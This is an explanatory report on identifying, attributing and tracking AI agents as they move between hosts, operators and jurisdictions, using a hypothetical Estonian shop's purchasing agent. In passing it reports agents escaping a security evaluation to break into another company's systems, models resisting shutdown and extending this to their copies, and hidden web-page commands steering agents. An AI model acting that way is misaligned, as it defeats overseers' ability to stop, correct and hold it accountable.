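# Identifying and tracking AI agents that move between operators and jurisdictions

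## What does it mean for an AI agent to move?

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools and services to pursue a task over many steps with little human direction. People use agents to compare prices, fill in forms, write software and place orders. Because an agent is software, the company that runs it can move it to another machine or country in minutes, hand it to a different company, or start a hundred copies. A supplier who has lost money to an agent has to find out which agent it was, who runs it now and who it was acting for. Identifying and tracking agents means keeping enough evidence to answer those questions.

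In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) considers liability perhaps the most compelling reason to identify an agent. If an agent books a trip and exceeds the budget, it helps to know which parties took part, what authority each had and what each did. She adds that a service may need quite different information for other purposes, and that sometimes it needs no identity.

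### The parts of an agent

In a hypothetical example, a woman who owns a kitchenware shop in Tartu, Estonia, has an AI purchasing agent that watches her stock, compares suppliers and orders up to €2,000 of goods a month. Operator A, a German software company, runs the agent on a server in Frankfurt.

The agent's decisions come from a model, a trained network that takes in text and produces text. Thousands of other agents may use the same model at the same time. An ordinary program calls the model in a loop. In the web-browsing agents that *FP-Agent* (2026) describes, the model receives the state of the browser at each step and produces a command, which the program executes. The agent's host is the machine or cloud service it runs on. The model is often elsewhere, in a data centre of the company that developed it, so the purchasing agent may be partly in Frankfurt and partly in Virginia even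 before anything moves.

Three further parts distinguish this agent from others that use the same model. Its instructions set the job and the limits ("buy only from approved suppliers"). Its memory holds past orders and notes, for instance that the Polish wholesaler delivers late. Its keys and accounts let it act, for example by logging in to a supplier's ordering site with a password or paying with a token. A single running agent with its own history is called an instance.

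The operator is the person or organisation that runs the agent and can stop it (some papers write "deployer"). The principal is the person or organisation the agent acts for, here the shop owner. A counterparty is anyone who deals with the agent, such as the shop owner's suppliers.

In *AI Identity*, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) similarly divide the technical side into the model, the configured agent, the running process and the authority delegated by a human or an organisation. They argue that people who conflate these end up solving the wrong problem. The four last for very different lengths of time. A model stays the same until someone retrains it, while a running process may end within seconds. Engineers do mix them up. Flanagan reports a 2026 discussion at the IETF, which writes many internet standards, about the identifiers in OAuth, a standard for giving one program permission to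 use an account on another. Those identifiers have not always distinguished a piece of software from a particular instance of it.

### Five things that can happen to it

The simplest move is a change of host. Operator A copies the agent's program, instructions and memory to a second server, starts the agent there and stops the original copy. The network address changes, but the operator and the principal stay the same. If the second server is in another country, the jurisdiction changes too.

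An agent's operator can change while the agent stays on the same machine. Suppose A sells its business and the buyer takes over the Frankfurt server with everything on it. Suppliers notice nothing, but the power to stop the agent has passed from A to the buyer. A change of host, operator or jurisdiction counts as a move.

Replacing an agent's model is not a move, though it may change the agent's conduct more than any move would. It can require editing only one line in a settings file. Copying differs from both moving and replacing the model because it creates two instances that start with the same memory and keys and then build separate histories. Otsuka and colleagues point out that anyone who holds a model's weights (the numbers that training produced) can run many instances at once, and that nobody can enforce uniqueness without tying an instance to particular hardware. Hadfield, Hendrycks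 and Wu (2026) add that operators can merge agents, and they want identity systems to work whether an agent exists for 20 milliseconds or 20 years.

In delegation, the fifth event, the agent asks another operator's agent to do part of the job. For example, the purchasing agent might ask a freight company's agent to book a lorry. Some of the shop owner's authority then passes to software that she did not choose and that operator A cannot stop, even though both agents stay where they are.

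Later in the invented case, operator A transfers the purchasing agent to operator B in Singapore, so the host, operator and jurisdiction all change on one day. A month later, B replaces the model with a cheaper one. Before Christmas, B copies the agent, and two instances buy for the same shop. Each change would raise new questions for an overseer, such as a regulator, an auditor or a court.

| Step | What an overseer would want to know |
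|---|---|
| Operator A runs the agent in Frankfurt | Who can stop it? What may it buy, and up to what sum? Which model, keys and accounts does it use? |
| A transfers it to operator B in Singapore | At what moment did B become answerable? Did A stop its own instance and erase the keys? Which orders were open at the handover? Did the shop owner agree? |
| B replaces the model | Which model made which purchase? Who decided on the change, and did anyone test the agent afterwards? Do earlier approvals still apply? |
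| B copies the agent | How many instances exist? Which of them placed a given order? Do they share one spending limit? Can B stop each of them? |

The spending limit is easy to get wrong. If each instance keeps a separate tally in its own memory, both can stay within a limit of €2,000 a month and the shop owner can still receive bills for €4,000. It is harder to determine whether the agent in the last row is the same agent as the one in the first, and that question needs separate tests.

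### Agents that travel and agents that stay put

None of these events takes place when an agent only acts on a distant system. Muse, a personal agent that Meta launched in September 2026, works in a browser on its own virtual machine, a simulated computer in a data centre. It can visit a shop in Lisbon and then one in Oslo without moving, because only its requests travel. The security company DataDome found that 99.3% of requests in a sample of Muse's traffic came from cloud services and content delivery networks, according to Help Net Security's *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (2026). A website that used to receive requests from a person's home connection now receives them from a data centre. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes the same difficulty for servers, which deal with intermediaries and can no longer observe the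 people for whom the agents act.

Software that moves between computers is an older idea. In the early 1990s, the company General Magic created Telescript, a language for writing mobile agents. A mobile agent stopped running on one computer, saved its data and its exact point of execution, moved across the network, and resumed on another computer. Some mobile agents followed a fixed route, while others chose the next stop based on the state of the network. Mobile agents were attractive because moving the program once replaced many exchanges of messages, and the program could keep working while its owner's device was offline. General Magic did not succeed, but other researchers kept building mobile agents and developed methods for locating them after they had moved.

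A Telescript program carried its whole logic with it, but much of a present-day agent's ability lies in a model that can stay in its developer's data centre. Moving the agent may therefore mean transferring only a small program, some text files and a set of passwords. The new host doesn't need a snapshot of the running process either, because the model can resume from the notes in those files. Mobile agents also chose when to move, whereas an operator normally decides for an AI agent. A possible exception is an agent that pays for its own hosting and relocates itself.

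### How much agent traffic there is

Most of the figures come from companies that screen visitors for websites, and the most quoted figures do not measure agents. In *Content Independence Day, one year on*, a report from the network company Cloudflare, Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear write that "agent traffic" has crossed a threshold because more than half of internet traffic is now non-human, but that share includes every sort of bot. AI training accounted for 52% of requests in June 2026 from the crawlers (programs that collect web pages in bulk) that Cloudflare could sort by purpose. Cloudflare's chief executive put the automated share of web-page requests that month at 57.4%, according to Observer's *Matthew Prince Wants Cloudflare to Gatekeep the Agentic Web* (2026). *terms.txt* (2026) contrasts this kind of count with the security company Imperva's figure of 53% for 2025, which includes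 requests between programs. The two are not directly comparable, and neither isolates AI agents. Hadfield and colleagues cite a Cloudflare figure showing that requests from agents rose by more than 1,700%, but without a starting level, this does not show how many requests agents make.

*The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (2026), from HUMAN Security, another screening company, does count agents separately. It divides AI-driven traffic into crawlers that gather training data, scrapers that fetch live information for chatbots and search, and agents that navigate pages, complete forms and carry out transactions. In December 2025, agents made up 1.7% of AI-driven traffic and an even smaller share of all traffic. HUMAN also reported that agent traffic grew 7,851% over the year, but warned that the 2024 base was very low.

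AI agent traffic has grown quickly in 2026. HUMAN Security's *State of Agentic Traffic* (2026) recorded a 27% rise in August, to a new high. Search Engine Journal's *Meta's Muse Now Sends Most AI Agent Requests One Security Firm Sees* reports that agent requests had reached about eight times the August level by October, and that Muse sent 59% of October's requests. The launch of Muse explains much of the increase, but without it the October total would still be roughly three times August's. Among DataDome's customers, requests from AI-driven browsers rose from 12.5 million in August to 58.2 million in September, or to 38.7 million without Muse.

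DataDome reported nearly 25 billion "AI agent" requests for the third quarter, but two Meta crawlers sent half of them, and requests from AI-driven browsers in September were less than 1% of that total's monthly average. Few agents buy anything yet. In HUMAN's October data, 1.9% of agent requests reached checkout or payment pages, which the Tartu shop's agent would use, and some of those visits may not have ended in an order. All these companies count requests, and one agent may send thousands, so we cannot tell from their totals how many agents changed operator or country.

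### Identification, attribution and tracking

Identification means establishing which agent one is dealing with. It usually relies on an identifier, a string that refers to one agent and lets people attach records to it. Attribution means establishing which agent did something and who is accountable for it. Tracking means keeping a current or historical record of where an agent runs and who operates it. An overseer may well want all three, but can achieve one without achieving the others.

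Suppose a Portuguese supplier receives an order under the purchasing agent's identifier and confirms that the identifier is genuine. The supplier has identified the agent but does not know that it now runs in Singapore. If many sham orders arrive that night without any identifier, the supplier also cannot tell whether the same agent sent them.

Attribution can succeed even when the supplier's check failed. Weeks later, an investigator matches the sham orders to payment records at operator B and uses those records to identify one copied instance and the people responsible for it. By then B has deleted the instance, and nobody has kept a record of where it ran. Something like this happened on a large scale in July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped an internal security evaluation and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators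 did eventually trace the agents to OpenAI, Hadfield and colleagues note, but a malicious operator that hid the evidence would be harder to find.

Tracking can also work without identification. Operator B may keep a perfect log of which machine each of its two instances ran on in every minute of December. If both use the same password at the same supplier, the supplier cannot tell which one it is dealing with, and B's log will not settle which of them placed a disputed order. Shared passwords and keys are common. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that 45.6% of organisations run their agents on shared keys, while only 21.9% treat agents as separate identities.

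### Signatures, credentials and attestation

Many bots identify themselves with a line of text that names the software, but anyone can type any name. HUMAN found that a significant portion of requests in the name of ChatGPT, Mistral and Perplexity bots did not come from those companies' machines. A digital signature is much harder to fake. The signer generates two linked numbers, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it publishes. Software computes a signature from a message and the private key, and anyone with the public key can then check that the holder of the private key signed exactly this message. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* lists ChatGPT agent and the remote-browser service Browserbase among the first agents that Cloudflare recognises by signed web requests. The signature proves only that the signer has the private key. Cloudflare notes that the customers who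 direct these remote browsers are not necessarily the companies that provide them. If B copies the purchasing agent together with its private key, both instances can produce valid signatures.

A credential is a signed statement of facts about an agent, such as who authorised it and for what. The shop owner's bank could issue one that contains the agent's public key, the limit of €2,000 a month and an expiry date. A supplier checks the bank's signature, then sends the agent a fresh random number to sign, which shows that the agent holds the matching private key and not just a copy of the credential. Flanagan observes that establishing an agent's authority does not necessarily require knowing who gave it, so the credential can leave out the owner's name. Otsuka and colleagues hold that when an agent passes authority on, every further grant must narrow the permission. The freight agent, for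 example, might get €300 for one lorry. A credential that names A as the operator is out of date once the agent transfers to B, but its signature stays valid until the credential expires or the issuer revokes it.

Attestation is signed evidence from hardware about which machine or software is running. In a common design, a security chip records a hash of each program as the machine starts, which is a short fingerprint that changes if any character of the program does. The chip signs the record with a protected key, and a distant party compares the hashes with the values it expects. The shop owner could then learn that B's server runs the same program as A's did, without taking B's word for it. Identity services can build on such checks. SPIFFE, a standard for identifying running software, provides for a service that verifies properties of a process before issuing it a short-lived certificate.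 It can therefore tell apart thousands of instances of one agent. Otsuka and colleagues consider it limited in scope because it "authenticates the container and not the content". A verified program may still order the wrong goods after reading a web page with hidden commands. If the program calls a model in another company's data centre, the chip in Singapore measures only the calling program, so B may be able to change the model without changing any hash.

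## When is it still the same agent after a move?

Suppose that in October a Polish wholesaler complains that the Tartu shop's purchasing agent cancels orders after the lorry has left, and an auditor files the complaint under the agent's identifier, PA-47. By Christmas, operator B runs two instances in Singapore on a different model, and both present PA-47. Whether the complaint concerns them depends on whether PA-47 refers to the process that ran in Frankfurt in October, the program with its memory, or the shop's whole purchasing arrangement. A valid signature cannot settle this, because both instances hold the same private key.

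An identifier needs a rule that specifies what it refers to and which changes end that reference. The rule is easy for aircraft because each tail number belongs to one aircraft, and an aircraft can't be copied quickly. For AI agents, a rule that is too narrow lets an operator shed a bad record by restarting the agent, while one that is too broad attributes one instance's mistakes to thousands of others that use the same model. Jones, Ladyman and Nefdt (2026) argue in *Counting (on) large language models* that much of the recent literature assumes an answer to the question of identity but lacks a framework for counting these systems. Three proposals do supply a rule for agents. One defines the agent by its interaction history, another by a maintained set of files, and the third by a legal entity that owns property.

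### An identifier for each instance

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines an ID as a container for an identifier for a single instance and a set of attributes. An attribute is any information that might matter to a person or program dealing with that instance, such as past incidents, test results, its instructions, the operator's name, or the other instances it has created. Attributes can describe a single instance, a user or a whole system, and the ID can contain them or link to them.

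Chan and colleagues define a system as a model together with the software that runs it. An instance is one use of a system, such as a single chat session, and corresponds to an initial user and a history of interaction. They chose this unit because earlier events in a session affect later ones. If an attacker has slipped hidden commands into a session, anyone who deals with it afterward has reason to want to know. Another person's session with the same chatbot is unaffected unless the two exchange messages or act on something shared, such as a bank account. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) uses the same unit for agents and notes that a network address may not reliably identify an instance.

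The identifier has two halves, one for the system and one for the instance. Chan and colleagues suggest rules for when each half should change, some of them only tentatively:

- When a user starts a new session, the operator generates a new instance identifier.
- When an operator reloads a saved instance, the instance keeps its old ID, since its earlier incidents may help to explain its behaviour. An operator that prefers a new identifier should link it to the old ID.
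- When a user asks for a second answer and continues both conversations, the two branches get separate IDs with links to their common ancestor.
- When software combines several instances into a composite, the composite gets a new ID, which can link to those of its constituents. The constituents may go on running by themselves.
- When someone fine-tunes a model, which means training it further on extra data, the resulting system gets a new system identifier with a link to the original one. Replacing the model also changes the system identifier.

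Tracking an agent depends largely on the links between an instance and its ancestors. Chan and colleagues note in a footnote that these links also make the exact boundary less important. If a branch were counted as starting with its ancestor's first message, its ID would still lead to the same information. But links are easy to lose. If a user pastes the text of an old session into a new one, the operator will see an instance without ancestors. The operator could search the user's sessions for similar inputs, but Chan and colleagues think this intrusion may be appropriate only when the stakes are high. The operator cannot see a composite that someone assembles on their own computer.

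The rules also assume a single operator. Chan and colleagues largely leave chains of operators, and agents that people run for themselves, to later work. An operator that reloads its own saved instance can easily keep the ID, but in the Tartu case B reloads an instance that A saved. If B runs it with different software, B's setup is by definition a different system, so half of the identifier changes even though the memory and the model stay the same.

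### A persistent core on replaceable machinery

Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, consider an owner who wants to keep one agent for years while replacing everything it runs on. They write the lasting part of the agent as P = (I, M, B). I is its identity, a stored description of its name, relationships and values. M is its private memory, including unfinished work. B is its "body", the versioned program with its prompts, tools and rules. The model, the harness (the program that calls the model), the host, and channels such as chat accounts can all be replaced.

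The lasting part can still change. In a pure move, the recorded versions of the identity and the body must stay the same, while the memory may grow (I′ = I, B′ = B and M ≤ M′). Here ≤ means that the later memory continues the earlier one in a way an auditor can check. A change to any of the three can accompany the move if it is approved separately.

Two copies of an agent have the same files, so Zhao and Zhao also require a record of which one may continue as the agent, and they specify a handover in six steps. In the Tartu case, A first stops taking new work and raises the authority epoch, a counter that marks whose turn it is to act. Software that follows the scheme rejects work under an older number. A then saves a checkpoint with the version of every component and the list of open orders. B validates the checkpoint before changing anything on its own server. It then connects the agent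 to B's model and accounts, loads the saved state, tests the result, takes the next epoch and resumes the open orders.

A valid move has to satisfy six invariants:

| Invariant | Requirement | In the move from A to B |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and lineage | The identity version and the record of descent survive; any update follows declared rules | B loads the same description of the agent and its ties to the shop owner |
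| Memory | Memory and unfinished work continue the recorded history, with no silent reset | The half-finished order for kettles is still open |
| Body | The new host runs the same program version, unless someone separately approved a change | The rule "buy only from approved suppliers" still applies |
| Authority | Within the governed deployment, at most one cooperating execution may continue as the agent and act with authority | A's instance can no longer place orders |
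| Capability | Changes in what the surroundings permit are visible and do not pass for changes of identity | If B's server cannot reach a supplier's site, the log shows a lost capability |
| Self-description | Names of hosts, processes and accounts do not overwrite the agent's identity | The agent does not start to give the name of B's server as its own |

Zhao and Zhao tested the scheme on their own software, Enoch. One established agent moved from a laptop to a desktop and back. It then switched from OpenAI's Codex to Anthropic's Claude Code, which replaced both the model and the harness, and finally moved from Slack to Telegram. Its identity, memory, program version and 22 old task numbers survived. In a second study, agents started a small calculation under Codex, continued it under Muse, another AI service, and returned to Codex. All five ordinary round trips succeeded at the first attempt,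 as did five comparison runs without a move. After the experimenters killed one process, the task resumed from its checkpoint and the software rejected an outdated reply.

The results support the bookkeeping more than the whole idea. The calculations involved only three numbers and a multiplier, a person relayed the messages to Muse, and Zhao and Zhao ran the checks themselves. None of the reported moves transferred an agent between companies. Zhao and Zhao's guarantees also don't cover a detached copy with its own working passwords. If A secretly keeps such a copy, a supplier that doesn't know about epochs will accept its orders until somebody cancels those passwords.

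Another approach is to recognise the agent by its behaviour. In *Persistent Identity in AI Agents* (2026), Menon defines an "identity hash", a short value that software computes from the agent's characteristic responses to a fixed set of probing questions. A changed value signals that the agent has drifted from its baseline, so the hash could alert the shop owner to B's cheaper model. However, it cannot be used to count agents, because two exact copies should produce the same value. Zhao and Zhao's benchmark, *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026), measures how faithfully an agent acts out its declared identity. They state that it is not meant to prove that two executions belong to the same party, since an authorised successor may behave differently and an unauthorised copy may answer every question about itself correctly.

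### Thin and thick identity

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) approaches the problem through liability law. It imagines a household in 2030 that lets an AI agent improve its internet connection. The agent starts seventeen copies of itself and consults agents built on other companies' models. Three months later, the FBI calls because the home network has been using a defence contractor's access points. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the one that approved the connection.

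What Arbel and colleagues call thin identity ties each act of an AI to a human who may have to answer for it, much as banks must know their customers. Thick identity divides AIs into lasting units with coherent goals, so that the law can penalize the one that misbehaved. They think the law needs both, because the responsible person may be abroad, insolvent or dead, and even a careful owner cannot watch every decision of an agent she uses to save herself work. Courts can punish an employee who commits a crime as well as, or instead of, the employer, and Arbel and colleagues want a comparable way to act on AI agents. They do not claim that the agents are conscious.

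They use a pair of twins to explain why the units have to match the goals. Whenever either twin misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty. If both are content as long as one of them gets her way, Anna can accept every punishment while Betty keeps the money she gained. The law should count indifferent twins as two agents and devoted twins as one. Likewise, B's two instances are one agent in this sense if each works to keep the shop stocked, whichever of them places the order. If each tries to fill its own order book instead, they are two competing agents, even though they have the same memories.

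Nobody can yet read such goals reliably from a model's internals, and a model's behaviour can be misleading. Arbel and colleagues list further difficulties: swarms, teams that mix several companies' models, gradual replacement of an agent's parts, short-lived instances, and copying. On copying, they cite an experiment in which Palisade Research told models that a shutdown would end the only copy of them. Models that already resisted shutdown then resisted more, and Arbel and colleagues infer that at least some models extend self-interested concern to their copies. The evidence is weak, because the added sentence also makes the scenario more dramatic, and the models may be reacting to that.

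### The A-corp and the argument from resources

Arbel and colleagues avoid searching for the goals by proposing a legal form under which AIs would sort themselves into units. An algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, is a legal person that humans own and AIs run. It can hold property, make contracts and go to court under its own registered identifier. The first AI manager receives a private key, with which it can issue tokens that carry narrower powers, such as permission to spend up to $100. The law would treat any act under a valid key or token as the A-corp's own act, no matter which AI performed it.

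Thin identity follows fairly directly, because founders would have to disclose who owns the A-corp and a sale would take effect only once it was publicly recorded. Owners would normally lose no more than their stake, but courts could reach their other assets if they had underfunded the A-corp, mixed its money with their own or ordered the wrongdoing.

The case for thick identity is longer, and it helps to separate the steps:

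1. An AI agent acts in ways that promote some goal. This is true by definition.
2. Nearly every goal takes resources, such as money, licences and above all computing power, without which the agent cannot run.
3. AI agents hold and use their resources through A-corps.
4. If an A-corp causes damage or breaks a contract, the law can take its property. An AI manager that shared its key unwisely has no claim to get anything back.
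5. The manager therefore has strong reason to give broad powers only to AIs that share its goals, and narrow, temporary ones to the rest.
6. Managers will make mistakes. An A-corp whose AIs pull in different directions will waste its resources and eventually stop running.
7. The A-corps that remain will mostly act as units with coherent goals, and the threat of damages will give them a reason to take care.

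The third step is false at present. The Tartu agent runs because its operator pays for the server, and it would keep running even if it owned nothing. Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary adoption will not be enough, so they want the law to require agents to use A-corps for economically significant actions, and to require businesses to check that they do. The fifth step depends on AIs being able to judge one another's goals, and Arbel and colleagues concede that an AI may not know even its own. The scheme therefore relies heavily on the sixth step, which works only if some A-corps fail. If a failed A-corp owes more than it owns, its victims may bear the difference.

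Ownership is another weak point. Arbel and colleagues admit in a footnote that an owner whose goals differ from the AIs' might take out all the assets as dividends and close the A-corp. AIs that expect this have less reason to protect the A-corp's property.

Arbel and colleagues answer three objections, one of which is that they treat software as if it had desires and fears. They reply that their argument depends only on behaviour, because an agent that pursues a goal will tend to avoid what obstructs it. This answers the objection about feelings, but how much current agents change their behaviour under threat of a fine is still an empirical question. Arbel and colleagues offer an online simulation for sceptics to try, but report no figures from it.

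Another worry is that an AI could behave well only until it is powerful enough to misbehave, and that an A-corp would help it grow rich in the meantime. They reply that courts can see and seize an A-corp's assets, that a lawful way to accumulate property makes breaking the law less attractive, and that other A-corps would have their own trade to protect. They do not claim that this alone makes AI safe. Seizure could not stop an agent powerful enough to ignore a court.

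Critics may also fear that A-corps would gradually take over the economy. Arbel and colleagues answer that someone will receive the profits of automation anyway, quite possibly a few AI companies, and that governments could tax A-corps and redistribute the money. Voters could also keep AIs out of critical sectors. This assumes voters keep their influence while wealth moves to A-corps, which is part of what the critics doubt.

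The article is also supposed to discuss single catastrophic harms and criminals who switch identities, but its chapter on objections covers neither. Switching matters a great deal for agents that move, since an operator could empty one A-corp of its assets and continue with the same program under another. A partial answer, in a footnote, is that registering and funding each new A-corp costs money. That may deter someone from creating a thousand A-corps, but probably not from creating a second one to escape a large debt.

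### The purchasing agent under each rule

The three accounts give different answers for the Tartu agent at nearly every step. The table adds two events to the agent's history, a wiped memory and a merger with the purchasing agent of a café in Riga, and assumes the shop owner has set up an A-corp.

| Event | Chan and colleagues | Zhao and Zhao | Arbel and colleagues | Liability | Incident record |
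|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hands the agent to B | Reloading keeps the ID, but no rule covers two operators | Same agent if the six invariants hold | Same A-corp | The A-corp answers before and after; without one, the date of handover matters | Survives only if B takes over A's records |
| B replaces the model | New system identifier | Same agent | Same A-corp | Unchanged for the A-corp; separate identifiers help show which model placed an order | Needs a link from the new identifier to the old one |
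| B wipes the memory | In effect a new instance | Continuity fails, unless this counts as an approved repair | Same A-corp | The A-corp still owes its debts | May be lost unless it also attaches to the user or owner |
| B runs two copies | Two instances with a common ancestor | Shared lineage; only one may continue as the original unless a policy coordinates them | One A-corp if both use its keys | The A-corp answers for both; otherwise somebody must establish which copy acted | Both inherit earlier incidents; later ones are unsettled |
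| B merges it with the café's agent | New instance, with links to both | Open question | No change within one A-corp; no rule for two | Unclear if the two had different owners | Links lead to both records |

When B switches to the cheaper model, the new system identifier marks the change, which is useful if a supplier later asks which model agreed to a price. Zhao and Zhao count the agent as the same because the model belongs to the replaceable layer, though they don't claim that models are equally good. They also warn that not every goal the agent remembers is safe or authorised just because its identity continues. An auditor who approved the agent after testing the old model has learned little about the new one, whatever identifier the agent carries.

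The wiped memory is a larger problem. An agent with no history is like a newly opened chat session, so the reason for linking it to the old ID, that past events still shape its behaviour, mostly no longer applies. Under Zhao and Zhao's rule, a silent wipe breaks the memory invariant, so the wiped agent is not a valid continuation. They do allow an approved memory repair, but set no limit on how much it may delete. Their rule stops a stranger from exploiting the agent's good reputation, but it doesn't stop an operator who is happy to give up that reputation to get rid of the October complaint. The A-corp handles this case better, because it owes the wholesaler the same sum whether or not any AI still has the order in memory.

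If there are two copies of the agent, the A-corp's manager could give each a token for €1,000 a month to keep their combined spending within the shop owner's limit. Zhao and Zhao would let one copy continue as the original and treat the other as a replica or descendant under a declared policy. They leave the details of running several copies as one agent to future work. Under Chan and colleagues' rules, each copy has its own ID, with links that lead back to the October complaint. That seems right because, as *Persistent Identity in AI Agents* points out, new agents started from the same configuration inherit what earlier ones learned. If the habit of late cancellation comes from the copied memory, both copies have it. It is less clear what to do when one copy misbehaves after the split. Chan and colleagues accept that an incident in one branch can be informative about another, but they do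 not say when it should appear in the other's record.

Merging is the least developed case. The new instance could carry links to both histories, so the café's suppliers might learn of the wholesaler's complaint, although Chan and colleagues accept that privacy may be a reason to omit some of that history. No one has said how to reconcile two memories that disagree about which supplier to trust, for example. When ordinary companies merge, the surviving company usually takes on the debts of both, and lawmakers could adopt the same rule for A-corps. Without that rule, a supplier with an unpaid bill might not know whether to pursue the owner in Tartu or the one in Riga.

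Operators gain by claiming an agent's approvals and good reputation, and by disowning its debts and complaints. A single test of whether it is still the same agent will therefore be too lenient for approvals or too strict for complaints. An approval could lapse after any change that might affect the test results it was based on, so B would have to test the cheaper model before using it. A complaint could still apply as long as the agent keeps any connection to the earlier one, such as its memory, program, keys or owner, until someone shows that the cause of the complaint is gone.

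## What happens to an identifier tied to a place when the agent leaves?

An auditor can decide exactly what PA-47 refers to, but the shop's suppliers may never see that string. Their logs are more likely to contain a network address, a web address, a login or the signature of a particular machine. These identifiers are location-bound, which means that what they refer to depends on a network, host, account or device. Whoever controls that place can give the identifier to something else after the agent leaves.

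### Five identifiers in everyday use

The table follows five common identifiers through two events, a change of server within operator A and the handover to operator B in Singapore.

| Identifier | What it refers to | A moves the agent to another of its servers | A hands the agent to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| IP address | A point where a machine connects to a network | Usually changes | Changes |
| Domain name or web address of the agent's description file | Whoever controls the name | Survives once A edits the entry | Survives if A transfers the name or redirects visitors, or if the shop owns the name |
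| API token or user account | An account at one service | Survives | Survives if B receives it, but A may keep a copy |
| Cloud workload identity | A role in one customer's cloud account | Survives within that account | Ends |
| Device-bound key | One chip | Ends | Ends, unless B takes over the machine |

An IP address is the number other machines use to reach a machine on the internet. Pitoura and Samaras (2001), in *Locating Objects in Mobile Computing*, explain that ordinary internet routing assumes the address identifies where a machine is attached, so the machine has to be on the network its address indicates. When A gives up its Frankfurt server, the cloud company can rent the same address to its next customer. If it does, a wholesaler who blocked the address because of the cancelled orders, or put it on a list of trusted buyers, will apply that decision to the new customer.

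Some operators publish a file that describes an agent's abilities and gives the address for requests. If A publishes it under its own domain name, B cannot edit it, and suppliers will reach B only as long as A redirects them. If the shop owner publishes it under the shop's domain name, she can change the entry herself on the day of the handover. But if nobody renews a domain registration, a stranger can register the name, put a new file at the old address and obtain a valid website certificate, because the usual certificate confirms only control of the name. Suppliers who saved the address would send their offers to the stranger.

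An API token is a string that a service issues to an account and accepts from any program that presents it. The token can keep working wherever the agent moves, but any copy that A keeps also works until the owner cancels the token. Accounts can also change hands unnoticed. If an employee of A opened the supplier account with a work email address, whoever inherits that mailbox can reset the account's password.

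With a cloud workload identity, the agent does not need a stored password because the cloud platform issues a short-lived credential to any program that A starts under a given role, such as "purchasing". The role stays in A's account after the handover, which protects the shop. But if A later starts another customer's agent under "purchasing", every service that trusts the role will accept that agent. On some platforms, permissions attach to the role's name, so a role that A deletes and then recreates under the same name regains its old permissions.

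A device-bound key is harder to copy than any of these because the chip that holds it is designed never to release it. A signature shows that this chip was used, regardless of which software requested the signature. When A's old server goes to a new user, that user's programs may be able to sign as the shop's agent, unless A erased the key or the suppliers stopped accepting it.

If A sells its whole business, server and accounts included, all five can stay the same although the operator has changed.

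### Why an overseer still wants to know the place

Every agent runs on a machine that some person or company controls, and a court in the same country can order them to hand over records or switch the machine off. Tracing an IP address to them takes fairly few steps. Public registers list which organisation holds each block of addresses, and the holder can often work out which customer used an address at a given time and cut the connection. A registrar can suspend a domain name, and a cloud company can disable a role. None of them has to understand the agent or get its cooperation. PA-47, by contrast, can be traced to someone only if somebody keeps a list linking it to them.

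Old addresses also remain useful as evidence, even though a location-bound identifier makes a poor name for an agent. A log entry with the Frankfurt address and the exact time of an October order still points to A after the agent has gone, and a German court can still reach A's records. The time matters as much as the address, since another customer may have had the address a week later.

The place shows who can stop one running process, but not who else has a copy. An order to A's cloud company achieves little if the agent left that server in November. A request may also come from an intermediary that passes traffic on. Because the model is in Virginia and the shop owner is in Tartu, the court with jurisdiction over the machine may have none over the people whose decisions matter.

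### How researchers located moving programs

To use a place in this way, an overseer has to know where the agent is now. Researchers worked on locating mobile agents in the 1990s and early 2000s. Many of their systems gave an agent a permanent name and recorded its location separately. *Algorithms for Location-Independent Communication between Mobile Agents* (Wojciechowski, 2001) describes two extremes. If every host stores the location of every agent, finding an agent is easy, but every host must be updated each time an agent moves. If no host stores any locations, moves require no updates, but finding an agent requires a search of the whole network.

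The practical schemes lie between the two extremes or close to the second. The message counts below for servers, pointers and broadcasts come from *A Comparison of Mechanisms for Locating Mobile Agents* (Baumann, 1999).

| Scheme | Messages per move | Messages to find the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Central or home server | 2 (an update and its confirmation) | 2 (a question and an answer) |
| Forwarding pointers | 0 | n + 1 along a trail of n pointers, then a reply |
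| Broadcast to N hosts | 0 | N + 1 if only the right host replies, 2N if all do |
| Mailbox that stays at home | None if the agent fetches its messages; an update if the mailbox forwards them | None; the sender writes to the mailbox |

Some systems use a central server, which an agent notifies before it moves. The server replies with the number of messages it has already forwarded, and the agent waits for all of them to arrive. It then moves and reports to the server when it has finished. The server holds new messages until then. Senders can go through the server or ask it for the agent's current host and write there directly. If the agent has already left that host, the host returns the message and the sender asks the server again.

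In a home-server scheme, each agent registers with a server at the place where it was created, and its name contains that server's address. Mobile IP, which extends internet routing to devices that change networks, works similarly. A device keeps a permanent home address, registers a temporary "care-of" address whenever it is away, and receives its traffic through the home network. Mobile phone networks also keep a home register for each subscriber.

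The drawback is that the agent's name is again tied to a place. Pitoura and Samaras point out that the home is permanent, so an object that moves away for good still depends on it. If PA-47 had its home on A's server, B would have to report every move to a competitor, and the name would stop working if A went out of business. Kastidou, Pitoura and Samaras (2003), in *A Scalable Hash-Based Mobile Agent Location Mechanism*, avoid a fixed home by using the digits of an agent's identifier to choose which of several directories records its location. An overloaded directory splits in two. The researchers tested this on ten computers in a local network, with 10 to 100 agents that each stayed half a second per computer. The average time to find an agent rose in proportion to the number of agents with one central server, but stayed almost constant with the divided directories. The experiment did not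 include a directory or an agent that refused to cooperate.

Forwarding pointers need no server, because an agent leaves a pointer to its next host each time it moves, and messages follow these pointers to the agent. In many systems the agent then sends its new location back so that the sender's next message can go there directly. Pitoura and Samaras report an analytical estimate for mobile phone users who move more than twice for every call they receive. Under certain assumptions, chains of fewer than five pointers reduced the total network load by 20% to 60%, compared with updating the home register at every move.

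Alouf, Huet and Nain, in *Forwarders vs. Centralized Server*, compared pointers with a central server using one moving agent, one sender and four machines. The server was faster on a local network of 100 megabits per second, while pointers were faster on a metropolitan network of only a few megabits per second. The test was small, since a central server is meant to handle many such pairs. Their mathematical model suggests that pointers might become faster on the local network once the server handles around 80 busy pairs.

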